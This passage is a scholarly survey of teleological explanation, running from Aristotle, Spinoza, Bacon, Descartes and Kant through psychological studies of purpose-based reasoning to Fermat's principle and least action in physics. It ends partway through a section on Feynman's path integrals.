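In *Physics* II.7, Aristotle includes "because it is better so" among the answers to "why", and specifies that he means better in relation to the being of each thing, not better without qualification. On the usual reading, this means that a part must benefit the animal that has it. *Teleology and Necessity* (Balme 1987) takes "good" here to mean useful from the animal's viewpoint, not judged good from outside. The fingernails in Timaeus' account would not meet this standard, nor would rain that falls for the farmer's corn.

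Aristotle's account of hawks' eyelids is an example of such an explanation. Hawks hunt from high up, so they need sharp sight. Aristotle believed that sharp sight requires moist eyes, which are easily hurt, so hawks have lids to cover them. Snakes have no feet because feet would only slow down such long bodies. One kind of octopus has a single row of suckers where others have two because its arms are too thin for a second row, though another row would presumably help it grip.

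These explanations all take an animal's way of life as given. Aristotle can explain why hawks have eyelids, but in his biology he never asks why hawks exist. He does once remark that sharks and dolphins have their mouths underneath so that their prey can escape while they turn over, though he adds that this also saves them from overeating. Passages in the *Politics* suggest that some living things exist for the sake of others, and Sedley has argued from them that Aristotle's whole system is centred on human beings. Gelber finds the arguments compelling, but sees little sign of such a scheme in the works on animals.

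### Does the end have to be good?

Scholars disagree about whether goodness itself explains anything in Aristotle's account of final causes. Gotthelf (1987), in *Aristotle's Conception of Final Causality*, holds that fundamentally it does not. An acorn has a potential to become an oak, and its growth realises that potential. According to Gotthelf, the growth is *for the sake of* the oak because the potential cannot be reduced to any combination of what earth, water, air and fire can do. We can then identify the mature state without any value judgement, as the one in which the organism is best able to maintain itself, and "good" for an oak means whatever contributes to that.

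The passages that fit this reading are about generation. Empedocles said the backbone is divided into vertebrae because it got twisted and broke in the womb. Aristotle objects that the seed must already have had the potential to produce such a backbone, and that a parent who had one must have existed first. Elsewhere he says that heat and cold cannot by themselves make flesh or bone, just as they can soften and harden iron but cannot make a sword.

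John Cooper takes the other side in a 1982 article, which Meyer quotes. He insists that the opponents in *Physics* II.8 think the organs are "formed as they are by necessity, but are good by coincidence". If so, they leave the goodness of teeth unexplained, and an account of how teeth form will not explain it. The wording of the *Physics* favours Cooper, since the challenge is that nature might not act "because it is better so", and Aristotle requires an end to be what is best. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle doubts that fire or earth could be the reason why things are good and beautiful. Gotthelf replies that in this last passage Aristotle wants to explain how good order comes about, and does so by a process that is by its nature a process *towards* order.

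Critics complain that Gotthelf has turned the final cause into a feature of the efficient cause, since a potential in the seed is what starts the growth. Gelber replies that efficient causes in Aristotle are always directed at producing some definite kind of change. Rosen (2014), in *Essence and End in Aristotle*, raises a different worry about relying on form. The form of an eye is sight, which is a power, but an eye exists for the sake of seeing, which is an activity. An eye keeps its sight in the dark, when it isn't seeing. A potential for form might therefore explain what the growth of an eye is for without explaining what the eye is for.

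Gotthelf and Cooper agree, against Meyer, that the powers of matter are not enough to produce an organism. On their readings, a complete chemical explanation of an oak would leave no role for Aristotle's final causes, while on Meyer's reading those causes could be kept.

Cooper's reading fits the text better but makes it harder to explain how the good produces its effects. Aristotle thought that elephants feed in water and have long trunks so that they can breathe there. Suppose that a herd's lake dries up permanently. The trunks are now no use for breathing under water, but the next calf will still grow one, because its parents had them. Cooper could reply that trunks exist for the good of elephants as a kind, living as elephants normally do. To test that, we would have to change what is good for the whole kind and see whether the trunks changed too. Plato's craftsman would notice such a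 change and could redesign the animal, but a nature can't notice anything. Aristotle never had to say what would alter a nature, because he thought that kinds never change.

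## The charge that final causes mistake the good for the cause

Plato and Aristotle disagreed about what brings about the good in nature, but neither doubted that something does. In the seventeenth century, several philosophers attacked the practice of explaining natural things by their ends. Baruch Spinoza, in the Dutch Republic, argued that such explanations treat effects as causes, and that people arrive at them by reading their own needs into the world. Francis Bacon in England and the French philosopher René Descartes made the more practical objection that these explanations are useless for studying nature. An explanation can be open to one of these charges and not to the others, though people now tend to merge them into the single claim that science did away with purposes.

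### Effects treated as causes

Spinoza writes in the *Ethics* that the doctrine of ends turns nature upside down, since "what is really a cause, it considers as an effect, and conversely". An animal must have eyes before it can see with them, and the eyes produce the seeing. On this view, someone who says that animals have eyes because of seeing treats seeing as the cause of eyes when it is their effect. Spinoza thinks this is obvious and gives no argument for it.

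Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, credits John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan with an argument that Spinoza could have used. Like the knife that never cuts anything, a foetus that dies in an accident at three months never reaches the end it was developing towards, so this end cannot have caused its development.

Spinoza accepted that people act on intentions. In the preface to *Ethics Part 4, Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions*, he considers the statement that a house exists for the sake of being lived in. He says it means that a man imagined the comforts of living in a house and so wanted to build one. The final cause is this desire, which exists before the house and is really an efficient cause. According to Spinoza, people treat the desire as a first cause only because they don't know what caused it.

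The charge of reversal therefore applies only to explanations in which the outcome itself is meant to be the producer, and it is hard to find a philosopher who gave one. Plato's craftsman has his plan before he starts work, and Aristotle insists that a parent with a backbone exists before the offspring that grows one.

Spinoza needs other arguments against a God who plans. His main one is that a God who acts for an end must want something he lacks, and so is not perfect. Theologians had answered that God needs nothing and acts to benefit other things by making them like himself. Spinoza replies that the same theologians admit God did everything for his own sake, since before the creation there was nothing else to do it for. This may embarrass those theologians, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a generous person can give without lacking anything.

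### The stone that falls from a roof

Spinoza's best-known example concerns people who defend final causes by asking questions. A stone falls from a roof onto a man's head and kills him. They say it fell in order to kill him, for how else could so many circumstances have come together? If you answer that the wind was blowing hard and the man was walking that way, they ask why both happened just then. If you answer that the sea had begun to toss the day before and that a friend had invited him, they ask why the sea was tossing and why the invitation was for that day. They go on until you take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

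The people in the example show only that denying their claim leads to a question nobody can answer, whereas a mathematician can prove a claim by showing that its denial leads to something impossible. Every chain of causes leads to an unanswerable question if one follows it far enough, so their method would prove equally well that the stone fell to spare the man a painful old age or, if it had missed him, that it fell in order to miss him.

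They are right that the coincidence is left unexplained, but wrong to assume that it must have a purpose. One history explains the wind and another explains the walk, but nothing further explains why the two coincided, just as nothing further explains why the debtor happened to meet his creditor in the market. If a witness had seen a man with a grudge on the roof, pushing the stone, a purpose would be a good explanation, because there would be evidence for it besides the lack of any other explanation.

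Spinoza applies the same criticism to people who marvel at the human body. They do not know what causes its structure, so they conclude that a supernatural art put it together. The comparison with the stone is weaker here, because the stone hits one man once, whereas the parts of the body fit together in one healthy child after another, which needs an explanation. Spinoza is right that ignorance of the cause is no evidence for a designer, but he did not know the cause either. He was confident there was no designer because of his earlier proofs that everything follows by necessity from God's nature.

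### Needs read into nature

Spinoza also tries to explain why nearly everyone believes in ends. People are born ignorant of the causes of things, he says, but they want what is useful to them and are conscious of wanting it. So the causes they know best are their own purposes. When they wonder why somebody did something, they ask only for the purpose, and if nobody can tell them, they imagine what would have led them to do the same. They find eyes for seeing, teeth for chewing, plants and animals for food, and a sun that gives light. They know they did not provide these things, so they suppose a ruler of nature did, one who has a mind like theirs and wants worship in return.

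Storms, earthquakes and diseases might have shaken this belief, but people explained them by saying that the gods were angry. When they saw good and bad luck come to the pious and impious alike, they said that the gods' judgements are beyond human understanding. Spinoza thinks the truth might have stayed hidden for ever if people had not found another standard in mathematics, which deals with the properties of figures and not with ends.

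Spinoza gives a similar account of value words. People call things good when they are useful, and well ordered when they are easy to imagine and remember. Music is good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner, and neither good nor bad for a deaf person. We can call a half-built house imperfect if we know what its builder intended. But people also form a general idea of what a natural thing should be like, and when a thing does not match that idea, they say that nature has blundered, as though nature had been working from the same idea. This would be Spinoza's answer to Aristotle's comparison of a monstrous birth with a doctor's mistake.

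Bacon makes much the same charge in *The New Organon* (1620), where he holds that final causes have more to do with human nature than with the universe. He says the mind cannot accept that the most general principles have no further cause, so in looking for something more remote, it falls back on what is closest to it. Thomas Hobbes, whom Kodaj quotes, also mocked the followers of Aristotle for saying that heavy bodies fall because they endeavour to be below, as if stones had desires.

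Explanations are most vulnerable to this charge when they say that a thing exists because it is useful to people, as in the claim that rain falls for the sake of the farmer's corn. Aristotle's explanation of hawks' eyelids is less vulnerable, because eyelids benefit the hawk whether or not anybody has a use for hawks. Spinoza lists teeth and the sun together, but teeth help the animal that grows them, whereas giving us light does not benefit the sun.

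Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. A man may believe that there is a burglar downstairs because he is nervous, and there may still be a burglar, but his belief is poor evidence of one. Likewise, if people would see purposes in nature whether or not there were any, the fact that a purpose seems obvious is no argument that it exists.

### Explanations that discover nothing

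In *The advancement of learning* (1605), Bacon does not deny that natural things have ends. He divides the study of natural causes into physics, which deals with material and efficient causes, and metaphysics, which deals with formal and final ones. He complains that Plato, Aristotle, the physician Galen and others brought ends into physics. Once they had said that the hairs of the eyelids are a fence for the sight, or that clouds are for watering the earth, they stopped looking for the physical cause. Bacon compares such statements to remoras, fish that sailors believed could hold back a ship.

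Bacon thinks that both kinds of explanation can be true of the same thing. We have eyelashes because they protect the eyes, and also because hair tends to grow around moist openings. The first explanation gives God's intention, and the second only a consequence. Bacon thinks God shows greater wisdom by using natural things that know nothing of his purposes, just as a statesman is cleverer if his agents serve his plans without knowing them. Aristotle had explained the hair on our heads in both ways, by protection and by moisture, so the complaint is unfair to him on this subject.

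Bacon is harsher in *The New Organon*, where he says that final causes corrupt the sciences, except those that deal with human action. He later compares the inquiry into final causes to a virgin consecrated to God, who "produces nothing", in a line that Kodaj quotes. Bacon wanted knowledge that people could use to produce effects. Someone who knows what makes hair grow may be able to grow it somewhere else, which they could not do if they knew only that eyelashes protect the eyes.

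Descartes left ends out of physics because he thought nobody could know them. He assumed that the ends of natural things would be God's purposes, and thought it rash to claim to have discovered those. The philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected that some of God's purposes are plain to see, for example in the valves of the heart. He said that no mortal can explain what forms the valves or gives them the right size, hardness and position, and asked why we should not at least admire the providence that designed them for their function.

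In *Objections V and Replies*, Descartes answers that God's purposes are all equally hidden, and that physical causes are much easier to discover. We have reason to admire God as the maker of the valves, but we cannot infer his purpose from them. Guesses about God's purposes may be legitimate in ethics, but they are futile in physics, where everything needs the strongest arguments.

This objection applies to any explanation that depends on knowing God's mind. It does not apply to explanations of human action, since people can usually tell us what they intend. Nor does it apply to the claim that a valve is useful to an animal, because an anatomist can learn that the valve lets blood through in only one direction, and that the animal sickens when it leaks, without having any opinion about God's plans.

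Bacon's charge that the search for ends produces nothing has a counterexample from his own lifetime. The English physician William Harvey published his account of the circulation of the blood in 1628, after years of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he tried to establish the motion of the heart by observation and never claimed to have identified the final cause of the circulation. But the chemist Robert Boyle later reported asking Harvey what had first suggested the idea. According to Boyle, Harvey answered that the valves in the veins let blood pass towards the heart and not away from it, and that he could not believe nature had put so many there without a design.

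If Boyle remembered correctly, thinking about purpose helped Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Harvey still had to do the experiments, and Bacon's warning still applies to anyone who would have inferred a purpose and looked no further. Leibniz also defended the use of final causes in discovery, with examples from optics.

### Kant's advice to judge as if

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), accepts a good part of the complaint about human needs. In the far north, snow protects the seeds in the ground, reindeer pull sledges, and the sea brings driftwood to people who have no trees. These things are useful to the inhabitants, but Kant sees no reason why anybody has to live there. He concludes that a thing's usefulness to something else does not justify calling it a purpose of nature.

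He thought organisms were different. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It grows by turning what it takes in into its own material. Its parts also depend on one another. The tree produces the leaves and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. Each part is both a cause and an effect of the others. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel moves another but does not make it, and a watch with a missing wheel cannot grow a new one.

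In this mutual dependence, causes still come before their effects, because this year's leaves feed the wood that bears next year's. But Kant still found it puzzling. In his example, which resembles Spinoza's example of a house, the rent comes from the house, and the owner's idea of the rent led him to build it, but a tree has no owner with an idea of leaves. Kant also thought that human beings could never understand how matter could organise itself into a tree without any plan.

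Kant's solution was that when we study an organism, we must judge it as if its parts were there for a purpose, without asserting that any purpose caused them. He calls such a principle regulative, meaning that it guides inquiry, as opposed to constitutive, meaning that it describes what the object is. He had begun to turn teleology into a method for inquiry in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Meer, in *Between Old and New Teleology*, argues that Kant left teleology's relation to the ordinary laws of cause and effect unclear there, and clarified it only in the later book.

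An anatomist who follows this advice will assume that an unfamiliar gland does something for the animal, then look for the physical process by which it does so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers in the early nineteenth century worked this way, treating the organism as both a means and an end while they looked for its chemistry. So Kant has an answer to the charge that ends are idle, at least for living things. He concedes the charge of projection, since he holds that the purposes we see in organisms come from the limits of our own minds.

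The drawback of Kant's view is that a part's purpose no longer explains why the part is there. Kant's anatomist may say that the valves benefit the animal, but not that the animal has them *because* they benefit it, which is what Socrates and Aristotle wanted to say. Nor can Kant easily explain why his advice works so well. We are usually right to assume that each part of a heart does something for the whole, but we learn nothing by assuming the same about a pebble. Our minds are the same when we study either, so the difference seems to lie in the objects themselves.

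Kant also declared it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had arranged. Darwin's theory of natural selection has since cast doubt on that claim. The advice to look for a use in every part can also encourage biologists to make up stories about benefits.

### What happens when people have to answer quickly

Spinoza's account of why people believe in ends is partly a psychological hypothesis, and psychologists have tested similar ideas. Deborah Kelemen of Boston University found that from about preschool age, children explain all sorts of natural things by purposes. In an interview, *Do leaves exist to provide shade* (2012), she gives examples of these explanations: rivers exist so that crocodiles have somewhere to live, rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them and smash them, and mountains came to exist so that the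 earth would be heavy enough not to fly away.

In a study she published in 1999, schoolchildren were more willing than adults to explain the properties of both living and non-living things in this way. When she told children beforehand how physical processes form things like rocks, only the fourth graders, aged nine or ten, moved at all towards physical explanations.

These answers fit Spinoza's view that people find purposes easily, but not his view that people have their own advantage in mind, because in them the river is for the crocodiles and the point on the rock protects the rock.

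Adults may know better than to explain nature by purposes, or they may only have learned to give better answers. To test this, Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge explanations of natural phenomena, and put some of the students under time pressure. Those students accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations, but they made no more mistakes on control items, such as the false physical explanation that hills form because floodwater freezes. Haste had therefore not simply made them careless about everything.

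In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) gave the same kind of test to people with far more training. They asked 80 scientists from universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT (Bostonia, *The Natural Design Default*, 2013) to judge 100 one-sentence statements true or false. One statement was that the earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. The half who had unlimited time accepted about 15 per cent of the unwarranted purpose statements, and the half who had about three seconds for each statement accepted about 29 per cent. The comparison groups, students and other members of the public, accepted roughly half.

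In a second experiment, academics in the humanities also accepted more purpose statements when hurried. They accepted no more than the scientists did, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Long education of any kind seems to make people less likely to accept such statements, and a scientific career does not reduce acceptance further.

Patheos' *Under pressure, even scientists say things exist for a purpose* (2012) reports that people who believed strongly in God, or who agreed that nature is a powerful thing, accepted more of the statements. Spinoza would have expected this correlation because he thought that seeing purposes leads people to believe in gods, but it would look the same if belief in gods led people to see purposes. Kelemen, quoted in Live Science's *Even Scientists Unwittingly See Purpose in Nature*, went further and suggested that our minds may be more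 naturally suited to religion than to science. That is a lot to conclude from the figures, since the scientists rejected about seven in ten of the unwarranted statements even with three seconds to answer.

Some of the scientists who hurriedly answered "true" may have been agreeing only that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet light, without thinking that it exists for that reason. It does protect the earth, and only the words "in order to" make the statement false. The statement about hills and floodwater has no such true part for a hurried reader to recognise. The psychologists bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin made a related criticism in 2013, proposing that purpose statements may express an appreciation of how living things and their surroundings are related, and need not reveal a belief that somebody designed nature.

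Adults' standards look more sensible when they have time to think. Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey reported five experiments in 2006 on when people accept an explanation by function. Their participants accepted one only if the function had helped to bring the thing about. Some participants required more, and the further experiments showed that the process also had to follow a general, predictable pattern. People who reason like this ask what brings the good about, as Socrates' critics did, and accept the explanation when there is an answer, so they are not treating an effect as its own cause.

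The experiments on haste show a bias towards accepting purpose explanations, but they cannot show that every such explanation is false, because the experimenters had to decide in advance which statements were unwarranted. For the ozone layer, they could rely on atmospheric chemistry. Sunlight splits oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone, whether or not anything below needs protection. Deciding whether an animal's front teeth are sharp *in order to* bite would require knowing how they came to be sharp.

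## Light rays and least action: explanation by an extreme value in physics

Descartes wanted no final causes in physics, yet a physical law he published in 1637 follows from a principle that looks like a final cause. The law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from one transparent material into another, such as from air into water. It is now named after the Dutch mathematician Willebrord Snell, who had found it before he died in 1626. Descartes derived it by comparing light to a tennis ball hit through a thin cloth. The French mathematician Pierre de Fermat thought this derivation was a fallacy. He tried assuming instead that light always takes the quickest route between two points, as McDonough (2009) recounts in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*.

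If light takes a path because it is the quickest route to a point, then the point where the light will arrive seems to help explain the path it takes. Leibniz welcomed this as a final cause in physics, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is one.

### The quickest way into the water

Suppose a lamp hangs 1 metre above a pool, and a coin lies 1 metre below the surface and 1 metre to the side. Light moves about three-quarters as fast in water as in air, so let its speed be 1 in air and 0.75 in water. If the light enters the water *x* metres along from the point directly under the lamp, Pythagoras' theorem gives the total time:

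*T(x)* = √(1 + *x*²) + √(1 + (1 − *x*)²) / 0.75

The straight line from lamp to coin crosses the surface at *x* = 0.5 metres and takes 2.609 units of time. Crossing a little farther along lengthens the part of the journey in air but shortens the slower part in water, which saves time at first. The quickest crossing is at about 0.589 metres and takes 2.602 units. Crossing at 0.7 metres takes 2.613 units, longer than the straight line. The physicist Richard Feynman compared the light's path to that of a lifeguard who runs some way along the beach before swimming out, as Glick (2023) mentions in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*.

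At the quickest crossing, a small shift to either side makes no difference to the time, to first order. In other words, the derivative of *T* is zero there, which gives

*x* / √(1 + *x*²) = (1 − *x*) / (0.75 √(1 + (1 − *x*)²))

The left-hand side is the sine of the angle *i* between the ray in air and the vertical. The right-hand side is the sine of the corresponding angle *r* in water, divided by 0.75. For any two speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, the same steps give Snell's law:

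sin *i* / sin *r* = *v*₁ / *v*₂

In the pool, the ray comes down at about 30 degrees from the vertical and continues at about 22.

Fermat did not expect to get this law. In *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, a letter of 1 January 1662, he says people had warned him that experiments agreed exactly with Descartes' ratio. He suspected that the true ratio differed from Descartes' by too little for observers to detect. When his own principle produced precisely Descartes' ratio, he was so surprised that he repeated the algebra several times. He had assumed that light passes less easily through dense materials, and Descartes had assumed the opposite.

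Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, replied to the letter in May. In *Clerselier a Fermat*, he objects that the principle is "moral", not physical, and cannot cause anything, because time does not move bodies. He considers a ray that has just reached the surface of the water. Many points below are equally far away, so the ray could reach any of them equally soon, and saving time gives it no reason to head for one rather than another. To pick the right one, the ray would have to remember where it had started and that it had orders to find the quickest way to the coin. Clerselier also asks who decided that nature should save time rather than distance, since the straight line is shorter.

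### Leibniz's most determined path

Leibniz took Fermat's side. Section 20 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) recommends the *Phaedo* against philosophers who were "too materialistic", and section 22 cites Snell's law as evidence that final causes can help people make discoveries in physics. Leibniz was sure that Snell had found the law by a method like Fermat's, and suspected that Descartes had learned it in Holland. Neither claim can be established now, and Fermat derived the law 25 years after Descartes had published it, so the law is weaker evidence for the usefulness of final causes than Leibniz thought.

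Fermat's principle also had a known counterexample. Suppose a mirror curves like part of a circle with a radius of 5 metres, and its middle is directly above the circle's centre. A lamp is 3 metres to the left of the centre and an eye is 3 metres to the right. Light reflects off the middle of the mirror and travels 11.66 metres to the eye. A route that touched the mirror 3 metres to either side would be only 11.21 metres long. Light therefore takes the longest of all the routes that run straight to the mirror and then straight to the eye. Fermat dealt with such cases by replacing the curved mirror with a flat one touching it at the point of reflection. This gives the correct angle of reflection, but Descartes' followers saw it as a makeshift fix for a faulty principle.

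Leibniz replaced the quickest path with the "most determined" one, meaning the only path of its kind. The point 3 metres to the left of the mirror's middle has a twin 3 metres to the right, with a route of the same length. Twins nearer the middle have longer routes, and at the middle they merge into one point, where the light reflects. Similarly, at the pool, crossing at 0.5 metres takes as long as crossing at about 0.68, and the twins merge at 0.589. In modern terms, light takes a path whose travel time is stationary, whether a minimum or a maximum.

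This gives the right answer for both kinds of mirror, but it weakens the connection with the good. It is much harder to see why anyone would prefer a route for having no twin than why they might prefer the quickest one. Leibniz's answer was that a wise God would favour laws that are orderly and that single out one value, as McDonough (2008) explains in *Leibniz's Two Realms Revisited*.

Leibniz knew the kind of objection Clerselier had raised, that a ray has no knowledge and does not look for the best path. He replied that the ray needs no knowledge, because a law of nature determines its path. A stone does not need to know the law of falling to fall. Any foresight the law required was God's, since Leibniz thought God had chosen all the laws of nature in creating the best of all possible worlds.

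Another objection was that explanations by ends leave gaps in the mechanical account of nature or depend on them. Leibniz agreed that this would be a mistake. He criticised theologians who said that light, weight and elasticity have no mechanical explanation, because their opponents could easily answer them and religion would suffer. He held that nature has two kingdoms. In the kingdom of power, everything has a mechanical explanation by efficient causes, and in the kingdom of wisdom, everything has an explanation by final causes. On McDonough's reading, each kingdom has a set of laws that would be enough by itself to account for every event.

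Leibniz explained reflection from a flat mirror in two ways. In the mechanical explanation, the light dents the surface, which springs back and sends the light upwards as fast as it came down. The light's sideways motion is unchanged, so it leaves at the angle at which it arrived. The other explanation starts from the positions of the lamp and the eye and looks for the longest or shortest route between them by way of the mirror. There is no longest route, because the light could always touch the mirror farther away, so it must take the shortest, which also has equal angles.

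Socrates dismissed his bones and sinews as mere necessary conditions of his sitting in prison, but Leibniz could accept a full account of them and still ask what the sitting was for. Explanations by physical causes and by purpose then no longer conflict. But the final cause is also no longer needed to explain how light moves, so Leibniz needs some other reason to believe in it.

### Choosing the quantity to fit the law

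One such reason would be that light really does minimise some quantity. But Fermat, Leibniz and later the French mathematician Pierre Maupertuis all derived Snell's law while disagreeing about which quantity it minimises.

La Chambre, who had written a treatise on light, believed that light travels instantly. In a postscript to his letter, Fermat told him that he could keep this belief, because the proof would work the same way with ease or resistance in place of time.

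Leibniz made this substitution for a different reason. He sided with Descartes in thinking that light moves faster in dense materials, which he said keep it from spreading out and so concentrate its force. On that view a ray entering water does not take the quickest path, so Leibniz multiplied the length of each part of the path by the resistance of the material. If the resistance is 1 in air and 4/3 in water, the quantity for the lamp and the coin is

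√(1 + *x*²) + (4/3) √(1 + (1 − *x*)²)

Since dividing by 0.75 is the same as multiplying by 4/3, this is exactly Fermat's formula, and the best crossing is again at 0.589 metres.

In a paper of 1744, Maupertuis accepted Newton's theory that light consists of particles that speed up in denser materials. According to Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, he wanted to reconcile this theory with the idea that nature acts in the simplest way. So he multiplied distance by speed and called the result the action. If light travels at speed 1 in air and 4/3 in water, the formula above also gives the action, which is 2.602 for the bent path and 2.609 for the straight one, the same values as Fermat's times. At Maupertuis' speeds, though, the bent path takes 1.971 units of time and the straight one 1.957, so light follows the slower path.

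Snell's law could therefore never show which quantity light keeps small, because anyone with a view about the speed of light in water could find a quantity to suit it. In the mid-nineteenth century, the French physicists Fizeau and Foucault showed by experiment that light travels faster in air than in water, as Fermat had assumed. This counts strongly in favour of least time, because Fermat had not adjusted his principle to produce Descartes' ratio, and it implied a difference in speed that nobody could measure for almost two centuries.

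The experiments do not show that light takes its path *because* the path is quick. In 1678, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had proposed that every point a light wave reaches becomes the source of a new wave. When a wave meets water at a slant, one side enters first and slows down, so the whole front swings round. Snell's law and Fermat's principle both follow from this. Huygens' account also answers Clerselier's objection, because the wave turns as a result of slowing down at the water's surface, wherever the coin is.

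### Maupertuis and the thrift of nature

Maupertuis believed his principle applied to more than light. He included mass in the product, so that the action became the sum of mass times speed times distance along the path (∫*mv ds*). He called it "the true expense of Nature" and held that every change in nature uses as little of it as possible. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler had independently stated an equivalent principle for a moving particle, but he gave Maupertuis the credit and for some years defended Maupertuis's interpretation.

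Most accounts say that this picture of a thrifty nature was abandoned because of philosophical criticism of final causes, or because concave mirrors provided a counterexample. Veldman argues that it failed because its supporters ran into problems when they tried to express it mathematically. The picture required action to be something nature could use up, nature to use as little of it as possible, and the same principle to cover every physical process. Each requirement ran into difficulties, and attempts to save one undermined another.

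Euler found that the sign of the action makes no difference to the mathematics, and that the action may have no natural zero. Money does have a zero, and paying it is different from receiving it. Since distance is speed multiplied by time, the action can be rewritten as a sum over time of mass times speed squared. Leibniz had called mass times speed squared living force and held that it is conserved. The mathematician Patrick d'Arcy asked whether action or living force was nature's real expense, and whether nature was saving it or keeping it constant. Jean d'Alembert remarked that one can multiply distances and times together however one likes and call the result action.

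D'Alembert and d'Arcy also pointed to concave mirrors, where the action is greater than on neighbouring routes. Euler found another exception in a bar that pivots at its middle and balances with a weight raised at one end. In that position, the quantity that should have been least was greatest. A defender could reply that nature prefers a minimum but does not always reach one, since the bar will not return to that position after a push. For the mirror, the defender could say that nature economises wherever the arrangement allows a minimum. Veldman thinks such replies could have sustained the theory if it had not also been supposed to apply to everything.

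Maupertuis wanted the principle to cover collisions and balanced levers as well as light. But a balanced lever does not move, so it follows no path and its action is zero. For levers he considered the action of a tiny imaginary movement, and for collisions he minimised the action involved in the change of velocity. He was therefore using three different principles under one name. Euler tried to prove that the principles for rest and for motion are equivalent. He argued that if nature intends to be sparing at each instant, it must also be sparing over the whole movement. But the quantity that came out smallest was a constant minus the action, which makes the action as large as possible. Euler answered that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself", although his argument had relied on nature being sparing.

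Veldman's account of why the theory failed is convincing, but his evidence that these difficulties changed Euler's mind is mostly that Euler stopped writing about final causes in connection with action after 1753. Euler never withdrew his earlier claims. D'Alembert's response is better evidence, because he went through the theory's mathematical problems one by one even though he disliked final causes and could have dismissed the theory on that ground.

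### What "least action" means now

The modern principle, which the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton put into its present form, uses a different quantity. At each moment, take the kinetic energy *T* that a system has because it is moving, and subtract the potential energy *V* that it has because of its position. The action *S* is the total of this difference over the time from *t*₁ to *t*₂:

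*S* = ∫ (*T* − *V*) *dt*

Maupertuis' principle, as Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange made it precise, compares paths that have the same energy but may take different times, while Hamilton's compares paths that take the same time but may have different energies. Both compare only paths with the same start and end points. The actual path must satisfy *δS* = 0, which means that a small change to the path leaves the action the same to first order.

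Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. If gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, it rises 5 metres. We can compare this with flights of the same general shape that also last 2 seconds but reach a different height. A higher flight has more potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball has to move faster to return in time, which raises the action. For a flight that reaches a height of *h* metres, the action is (4/3)*h*² − (40/3)*h* joule-seconds. This is −33.3 for the actual flight, lower than the −32 for a flight of 4 or 6 metres. If we measure height from a floor 1 metre below the hand, the action of every flight falls by 20 joule-seconds but the ball moves in the same way, so it would be strange for nature to be saving action when its amount depends on where we start measuring.

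The ball's action really is a minimum. A weight on a spring shows that this is not always so. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to swing there and back, and we follow it for a time *τ*. Compare its actual motion with one that departs from it in a single hump, *ε* sin(*πt*/*τ*), which is zero at the beginning and the end. The altered motion has more action than the actual one by

(*mε*²*τ*/4)(*π*²/*τ*² − *ω*²)

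where *m* is the mass and *ω* is 2*π* divided by the period. If we follow the weight for less than half a period, here 1 second, this difference is positive and the actual motion has less action. If we follow it for longer, the difference is negative and the altered motion has less. Alterations with many humps still have more action than the actual motion, so it is not a maximum either. The spring and the weight do nothing new when the first second is over. Whether the action counts as least depends on how long we decided to watch.

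Physicists still call it the principle of least action. *Between Laws and Models* (Butterfield, 2004) quotes Hamilton's 1833 complaint that the quantity supposedly economised "is in fact often lavishly expended". He preferred to speak of *stationary* action.

### From the whole path to each moment

Lagrange, who did much of the mathematical work, thought that the principle had no metaphysical meaning. He called it a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics. For a particle moving along a line, the connection takes only a few steps. Add a small change *η(t)* to the path *x(t)*, with *η* zero at both ends. Writing dots for rates of change and *V′* for the slope of the potential energy, the first-order change in the action is

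∫ (*m ẋ η̇* − *V′(x) η*) *dt* = −∫ (*m ẍ* + *V′(x)*) *η dt*

where the second form comes from integrating by parts. If this has to be zero for every possible *η*, the expression in brackets must be zero at every moment, so *m ẍ* = −*V′(x)*. This is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force.

Butterfield thinks this result is a strong reason to reject final causes here, and that reason does not depend on any general dislike of them. The equations that follow from the principle need only the positions and velocities at the start, even though the principle mentions the end of the path and so seems to let the end help determine the way there. We can therefore say that the starting conditions and the equations determine the path, and that the value of the action is a consequence.

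Butterfield claims only that this reading is "surely just as good" as the other, which by itself would leave the two tied. The derivation also works in reverse, since Newton's law implies that the action is stationary. A tie would fit Leibniz's view of two kingdoms. To break it, we can change the end of the path and see whether anything earlier changes. If someone leans out of a window and catches the ball on its way up, the ball will have followed the same path to that point as if nobody had been there. Where the ball ends up depends on the throw and on what gets in its way, but the throw does not depend on where the ball ends up, unless the thrower was aiming.

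The same is true of light. Suppose we replace the water in the pool with glass, in which light travels about two-thirds as fast as in air. A ray that leaves the lamp in the old direction now lands about 5 centimetres short of where the coin was. Some light still reaches that place because it left the lamp in a slightly different direction, not because any ray changed course in order to get there. A lamp sends out light in many directions, and we can use the principle of least time to work out which of these rays will arrive at a given point.

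### Adding up all the paths

Feynman's formulation of quantum theory offers a reason why the action is stationary. To find the probability that a particle will go from one place to another, we consider every path between them, including absurd ones. Each path contributes a number that we can picture as an arrow of fixed length. The arrow's angle is *S*/*ħ*, where *S* is the path's action and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2*π*, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. We add the arrows end to end, and the square of the resulting arrow's length gives the probability.

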